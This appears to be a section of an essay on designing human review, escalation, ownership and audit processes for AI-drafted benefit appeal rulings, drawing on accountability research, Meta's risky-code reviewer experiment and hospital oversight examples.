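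A trial of about 150 reviewers could be enough. Suppose reviewers open the page that reveals a seeded error 60% of the time when they can't escalate and 50% of the time when they can. If each reviewer sees ten seeded errors, and consistent differences between reviewers account for a tenth of the variation, about 75 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The main result would be the number of faulty drafts that still go out after both reviews. If reviewers who can escalate open fewer of the pages that would reveal a fault, and escalate sound drafts as often as faulty ones, escalation is replacing scrutiny. If they read less but escalate mostly faulty drafts, and fewer faults go out than with random second checks, the two reviewers are dividing the work sensibly.

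## Designs that keep someone answerable

Organisations have to design their escalation pipelines before anyone has run such a trial. Most available designs assume that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. Experiments support that assumption for some kinds of accountability but not others.

### What reviewers should have to answer for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than those accountable for nothing. Accountability for response times, or for how well they tracked a moving target, did not have this benefit.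 An appeals office that judges referees by the number of cases they close is therefore using the wrong measure.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

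Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that professional pilots were harder to influence. Making some of them accountable during simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did perform better, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Telling a referee that she is responsible may likewise change little if she already thinks so, or if she doesn't expect anyone to ask about her decisions.

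In a 1999 review of the wider research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before deciding and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. If they know those views, they can just give the answer that person wants. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that employees usually know who will judge them. He also points out that nobody knows how long the effects last, since most of the experiments were short.

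Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished between answering for how one reached a decision (process accountability) and answering for its outcome. Process accountability has tended to do better in laboratory studies. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and give better calibrated probabilities. Both would help a first reviewer, who has to judge how likely a draft is to be faulty.

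The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability gave better results when people could weigh each piece of information separately, but not when they had to judge the pieces in combination. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine laboratory experiments and found no overall difference. Process accountability did better on simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and outcome accountability did better on complex ones, by 0.48. These averages are not very reliable, because only three of the experiments counted as simple, results varied widely within both groups, and the listed numbers of participants add up to 1,362 although the paper gives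 a total of 1,080.

A referee's work includes both simple and complex tasks. Comparing the dates in a draft with those in the file is simple, so an office could ask her which documents she compared. Deciding whether unsafe staffing gave a man good reason to quit requires weighing several facts together, so it may be better to check whether she was right.

Patil and colleagues also warn that laboratory studies may overstate the benefits of process accountability. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find a method they could defend to anyone. Employees generally know the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking. A referee who always has to tick "compared with file" will soon tick it automatically. She would find it harder to prepare for an auditor who picks one of her cases at random and asks how she decided it.

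### At escalation: a note and a list

The escalation form should ask for the first reviewer's provisional decision, her reason, the specific question to be settled, and anything she has not examined.

The new part is the question, which a colleague should be able to answer in a sentence or two, and the answer should settle all or most of the case. For example, a reviewer could ask "Does unsafe staffing count as good cause if the worker complained in writing before he quit?" but couldn't just write "please advise." A reviewer who can't think of such a question may be able to decide the case herself, or may not have read enough of it to know what is wrong.

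The form should appear when the reviewer opens the case, because research on accountability suggests that people need to know in advance what they will have to explain. If it appears only after she presses "refer", she has already decided how much to read. The form should also accept "not examined, conflict of interest" as a complete answer, so that reviewers with good reasons not to read a file don't have to make something up.

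Requiring a reviewer to write a note giving her reason may not improve her own judgment. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023), having to justify how they made a judgment did not make people more accurate or change their approach. The note more dependably helps the second reviewer, who learns where to look and what nobody has read. The first reviewer could also have a language model write a plausible note, but asking for a page number makes that easier to detect because an auditor can check the page.

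Notes help only with cases that the first reviewer already doubts, but written criteria can also cover some that she doesn't doubt. The criteria might require her to escalate any case in which the guidance doesn't apply, she lacks the authority to make the correction, or a mistake could not be undone. They could also include facts that software can check, such as whether the file contains a document that the draft doesn't mention. In the care home case, this document check would send the appeal to a second reviewer even if the first found the draft entirely convincing.

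Such rules can create a lot of extra work. If 150 of every 1,000 files contain a document that the draft doesn't mention, the rule creates 150 escalations, most of them about irrelevant payslips. The office could instead require the first reviewer to open each of those documents, say whether it matters, and escalate only those that do. This takes less work but relies on her judgment again.

### Meta's second reviewer for risky code

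Meta has tested a design that combines a written criterion, a named reviewer and a required reason. An AI model estimates how likely each code change is to cause a serious fault. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 15,794 changes that scored in the riskiest 5% into two groups. One group had the normal review by a colleague. For the other, software also assigned a suitable reviewer by name.

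If an author in the second group tried to release a change without approval from the assigned reviewer or another highly recommended one, and the change was still risky, the software displayed a warning. The author could continue after giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, and the software kept a record. Authors and reviewers could also reassign the review by giving a reason, such as the assigned reviewer not knowing the code.

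| Measure | Change with the new process |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the risk threshold | 9.6% more |
| Changes abandoned by their authors | 13.1% more |
| Long comments from reviewers | 9% more |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | 1% more |
| Time from first publication to release | 0.5% more |

These increases, including the 9.6%, are relative rather than in percentage points. The process took very little time, and code authors seem to have become more cautious. Reviewers didn't formally reject significantly more changes, which the researchers attribute to comments that persuaded authors to withdraw their code.

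None of the measures counts faults that reached users, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. An author could also avoid the extra review by reworking the code until its score fell below the threshold, which may have made the code safer or only lowered its score. Adding a reviewer increased total reading time by only 1%, perhaps because many of the added reviewers did little or because other reviewers read less when one was added.

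Engineers complained that the software often picked reviewers who lacked the right background. The researchers built a new version that gave more weight to how actively a colleague had commented on related work, and compared it with the old one on 5,372 changes. Its reviewers made 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes, and total reading time rose by 10.8%. The share of changes that ended with a low risk score did not differ significantly. More approvals could mean better matches or more rubber-stamping, so the increase in reading time is more encouraging.

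An appeals office could copy the logged exception by letting a referee issue a ruling that the criteria require her to escalate, provided she first gives a reason under her own name. Urgent cases would not get stuck waiting for a second review, and the referee would have to answer for each one that skipped it.

### At hand-over: one owner at a time

A case can go missing if the first reviewer thinks she has passed it on and the second doesn't know that he has it. To prevent this, the first reviewer should remain the named person who must answer for the decision (the owner) until another named person accepts the case. Sending it to a shared inbox would not end her ownership, because no named person would have accepted it.

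Companies that run online services use this kind of rule when something breaks. One engineer is on call and has to acknowledge each alert within a set time. If she doesn't, the software alerts the next person on the list. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives five minutes as a typical response time for urgent problems and thirty for less urgent ones. Many teams also name a second engineer to catch alerts the first one misses.

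A rota makes it clear whose turn it is, which a shared queue doesn't. Suppose each person on an appeals office's rota misses 10% of deadlines. If they miss them independently, a case will get past both the first person and a deputy 1% of the time, and past a manager as well 0.1% of the time. The real figures would be higher, since a public holiday or a broken notification system affects everyone at once. A case that nobody accepts should therefore stay with the first reviewer and appear on her screen as unaccepted.

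An acknowledgement shows only that someone has taken the case. An engineer can acknowledge an alert and go back to sleep, and a referee can accept a case and approve it minutes later without reading it. Deadlines for accepting cases reduce delay and confusion, but the office needs other ways to check the quality of the review.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina applied the same idea to warnings from an AI system. Its software, Sepsis Watch, estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital assigns a nurse on its rapid response team to watch the list of patients at risk. She reviews the records of those with high scores and phones the emergency physician, who decides on the diagnosis and treatment. She then checks whether the patient receives the treatment on time.

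Duke therefore separates two jobs that escalation often blurs. The physician answers for the medical decision, and the nurse answers for making sure that somebody makes it and acts on it. A junior referee could be responsible for an escalated case in the same way as the nurse, even without the authority to decide it. While the case waits, she would have to press for a reply, tell the claimant about the delay, and alert someone if waiting would do harm. Holding her responsible for the eventual ruling as well would make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for an outcome she had little control over.

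In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe how much Sepsis Watch depended on the nurses' skill in judging when to interrupt a busy doctor and how to present a machine's warning to someone who outranked them. Hospitals that copy the software without paying for this work may not get the same results. Duke introduced the software and the nurse's role together, so its experience can't show how much the role contributed.

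When a colleague accepts a case, the first reviewer should remain responsible for what she wrote. If she wrote that she compared the draft with the file, she still answers for that statement, even though the colleague now makes the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable example of overlapping responsibility from air traffic control, where each controller is responsible for her own sector and for problems at its boundary with the next one.

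The main drawback of this rule is that the first reviewer accumulates cases she is responsible for but can't settle. If she escalates five a day and colleagues take four days to accept each one, she will have about 20 on her list. If they take half a day, she will have two or three. The second reviewer must also be able to decline a case, for example because the note is empty or the question needs a different specialist. Frequent refusals would show that the criteria or the rota needs changing.

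### At second review: a fresh view and an answer back

The second reviewer should record a view of the case before seeing the first reviewer's note, because people who see a reliable colleague's findings tend to check less. The second reviewer should then read the note, answer the question in it, and make the final decision. If they change their mind, they should record why.

Reading the whole file takes the second reviewer longer than answering only the question. Suppose an office escalates 30 cases a week, a full reading takes 20 minutes and a specific question takes five. Reading every case in full would take ten hours a week, while answering only the questions would take two and a half. If the office chose one case in five at random for a full reading, the total would be four hours. The second reviewer would learn whether to read the whole file only after accepting the case, so he couldn't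 pick the easier ones.

The compromise would leave 24 cases a week in which nobody rechecks the parts the first reviewer found acceptable. It therefore suits an office whose first reviewers are good at finding the main problem. An office that doesn't yet know how good its first reviewers are should begin with full readings.

The result should then go back to the first reviewer with a short explanation. Otherwise she may escalate the same question every week, or never learn that her provisional decisions are usually right. Her colleague can also be wrong, so she should be able to reply that he misread the letter. If the answer would apply to other cases, someone should add it to the written guidance. These steps take a few minutes per case and could prevent many later escalations.

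A workshop study supports the claim that overseers want feedback, but not that feedback makes them more accurate. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had graded students' answers. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, then realised they couldn't finish. The participants were unsure what they were responsible for and disagreed about it.

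When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, so that people would look for patterns and important cases instead of regrading each one. One group separated the job of finding errors from the job of fixing them. Faas and colleagues drew up 12 design considerations from the workshops and from theories of good work, including a clear role and visible results from each intervention. They did not test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors.

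Removing the individual buttons could make sense for a quiz but would be a poor choice for benefit rulings. Nobody would be answerable for any particular ruling, and each claimant needs a decision that someone can explain.

### Across the pipeline: intake, audits and an owner for the system

Good notes and clear ownership won't help if drafts arrive faster than people can read them. At the speeds expected in Nevada, the AI tool could produce 96 drafts in an eight-hour day, while a referee who did nothing but check drafts could get through 16 to 48.

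The office should release only as many drafts as its first reviewers can examine properly, and keep expected escalations within the second reviewers' capacity. Google's book similarly suggests that on-call engineers handle no more than two incidents in a twelve-hour shift, because each one needs several hours of follow-up. If the queue passes a set length, the office should slow the drafting or add reviewers instead of cutting the time spent on each case.

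The drawback is that claimants may wait while finished drafts sit on a server. A manager will find this delay hard to defend when the tool was supposed to clear a backlog. But releasing the drafts would only move the wait to the reviewers' desks or shorten the review. If the office accepts less checking so that people get paid sooner, someone should make that choice openly and sign it.

Only regular audits of cases that nobody escalated can find the faults that nobody suspected. An auditor who didn't handle the case should read the whole file, and deliberately planted errors can test whether referees and auditors notice faults. The findings should go to the person responsible for the system as well as to the referee, because if ten referees miss the same kind of fault, it is unlikely that each was independently careless.

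That person is the owner of the batch or system. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues argue in a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly and usually need several layers of it. People in the real-time layer check and can correct individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns across many outputs and can redesign or retrain the AI, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. A referee who notices that the tool keeps dropping attachments can correct individual rulings but needs someone in the systemic layer to fix the tool.

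The framework includes a template for an organisation to record who monitors what, what authority they have, and when they must intervene. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two people with formal oversight roles would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding the overlap on paper is much better than finding it after a mistake. But the exercise tested whether the template was useful for thinking about oversight, not whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

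In an appeals office, the system's owner should have the power to stop the tool, change the intake and move staff. Without that power, she would apologise in public for conditions that someone else controls.

### Whether scoring escalations would silence warnings

These designs all make escalation more visible, and some make it more work. A critic could reasonably object that reviewers will respond by withholding warnings, including ones that matter. The objection applies most directly to charging for escalations, like the fee Takáts proposed for banks' reports.

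The Nevada example shows why a charge is risky. The organisation wants the reviewer to escalate to a careful colleague when the chance of a fault is at least about 4.3%, but her own interests lead her to escalate at 0.6%. A charge of 3.7 per escalation would raise her threshold to 4.4%, almost exactly where the organisation wants it.

That calculation assumes that every faulty ruling comes to light. If only one in ten does, the same charge has a very different effect:

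| What escalating costs her | Lower limit if every error comes to light | Lower limit if one error in ten comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a few clicks | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| A charge of 3.7 | 4.4% | 42% |
| A note that takes 2 units of effort | 2.6% | 25% |
| The same note, but also required for approvals | 0.6% | 5.9% |

If most errors stay hidden, a reviewer facing the charge would approve a draft even if she thought it had a 40% chance of being wrong. To set the charge correctly, an office would have to know how often its errors surface, and an office that knew this would already be finding many of them. A charge is a bad idea for benefit rulings, because people who lose may never appeal.

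Writing the note also takes effort, which discourages her from escalating and could by itself raise her limit to 25%. The remedy is to make the other choices equally demanding by asking her to name the documents she checked and give a short reason when she approves or rejects a draft too. This removes the advantage of approving, but it takes time. If each note takes two minutes and an office approves 180 drafts a week, its reviewers will spend six more hours a week writing.

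Scoring a reviewer by results would also discourage useful escalations. A draft with a 5% chance of being faulty is worth sending to a careful colleague, but about 19 out of 20 such drafts will be sound. A manager who counted those escalations as mistakes would soon teach her to escalate only the obvious faults.

People also adjust what they say to suit whoever judges them. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always make them rely on the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what the people judging them would find acceptable. Similarly, a referee whose manager complains about "too many referrals" knows that the manager wants fewer of them. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects of accountability from earlier studies, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

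A better approach is to require reasons and score their quality, without penalising frequent escalation. Every few months, someone could take ten of a referee's notes and check whether in each one she points to something in the file, asks a question that a colleague could answer, and says what she left unread. The scorer should not know how the cases ended, because a good question can look foolish once the answer turns out to be simple. The scorer should also score a few of her reasons for approving drafts. The number of escalations would go to whoever plans the second reviewers' time, and would not appear in her appraisal.

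The office would still need a way to deal with a reviewer who escalates nearly every case. If the audits show that her escalations contain no more faults than her approvals, a manager should first find out whether she has the time, training and authority to decide the cases herself.

Small differences in tone may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They think the second sounds more respectful and could lead to better thinking, but the effects of the wording still need study.

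This reply rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Nobody has published a comparison of reviewers of AI output who could escalate freely, had to give reasons, or paid a charge. Meta's experiment comes closest. It required a reason for avoiding extra review rather than for requesting it, and authors still worked quickly. This approach is promising because the person who wants to skip the check has to explain why. An office could require a reason for not escalating cases on the must-escalate list, while keeping voluntary escalations as easy as possible, with a short note and no score for the first few months.

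### The care home appeal in a redesigned pipeline

Suppose that the appeals office has four first reviewers, who each read ten drafts a day at 30 minutes each. That makes 200 drafts and 100 hours of reading a week. A senior referee is on duty for two hours a day, enough for 20 full second readings a week, and another spends five hours auditing ten approved rulings. Second readings and audits therefore add at most 15% to the reading time. The care home worker's appeal would go through these steps:

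1. The head of appeals, who owns the system, releases 40 drafts for the day and holds the rest. The software assigns this one to a first reviewer, who becomes its owner. It also lists the documents in the file that the draft doesn't mention, including a letter on page 14.

2. The first reviewer reads the letter, in which the man complained about unsafe staffing before he quit. The guidance doesn't say whether this is a good reason to leave, so the written criteria require her to escalate.

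3. She records that she would allow the appeal, because the draft ignores the letter. Her question is whether unsafe staffing counts as good cause after a written complaint. She adds that she has not contacted the employer, and marks the case as urgent because the man has no income while he waits.

4. The software sends the case to the senior referee on duty, who has four working hours to accept it. If he doesn't, it goes to his deputy and then to the head of appeals. The first reviewer remains the owner until one of them accepts, and the draft can't take effect because a deadline has passed.

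5. The senior referee accepts and reads the file without seeing her note. He misses the significance of the letter and records that he would deny the appeal. Then he opens the note, returns to page 14 and phones the care home, where a manager confirms that the man had complained twice.

6. He allows the appeal, signs the ruling as its owner, and writes that the letter and the phone call changed his mind. His first view stays on the record.

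7. The first reviewer receives the decision and his explanation the same day. The office adds the answer to its guidance, so that she and her colleagues can settle similar cases themselves.

8. At the end of the week, the auditor finds another approved ruling that ignored an attachment. The head of appeals stops releasing drafts for files with attachments until engineers have found the fault, and has someone recheck the recent denials in such cases.

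The pipeline could still fail if the first reviewer dismissed the letter as irrelevant and the auditor didn't pick that case. With ten audits a week, the office would check about 500 approved rulings a year. If 2% of those were faulty and the auditor missed none, it would find around ten a year, so it would need months to notice a small rise in the error rate.

But if the care home challenges the ruling, the senior referee can explain why he allowed the appeal, and the first reviewer can explain what she had and hadn't checked. The head of appeals would have to explain why the tool was leaving out attachments and how long she had known.
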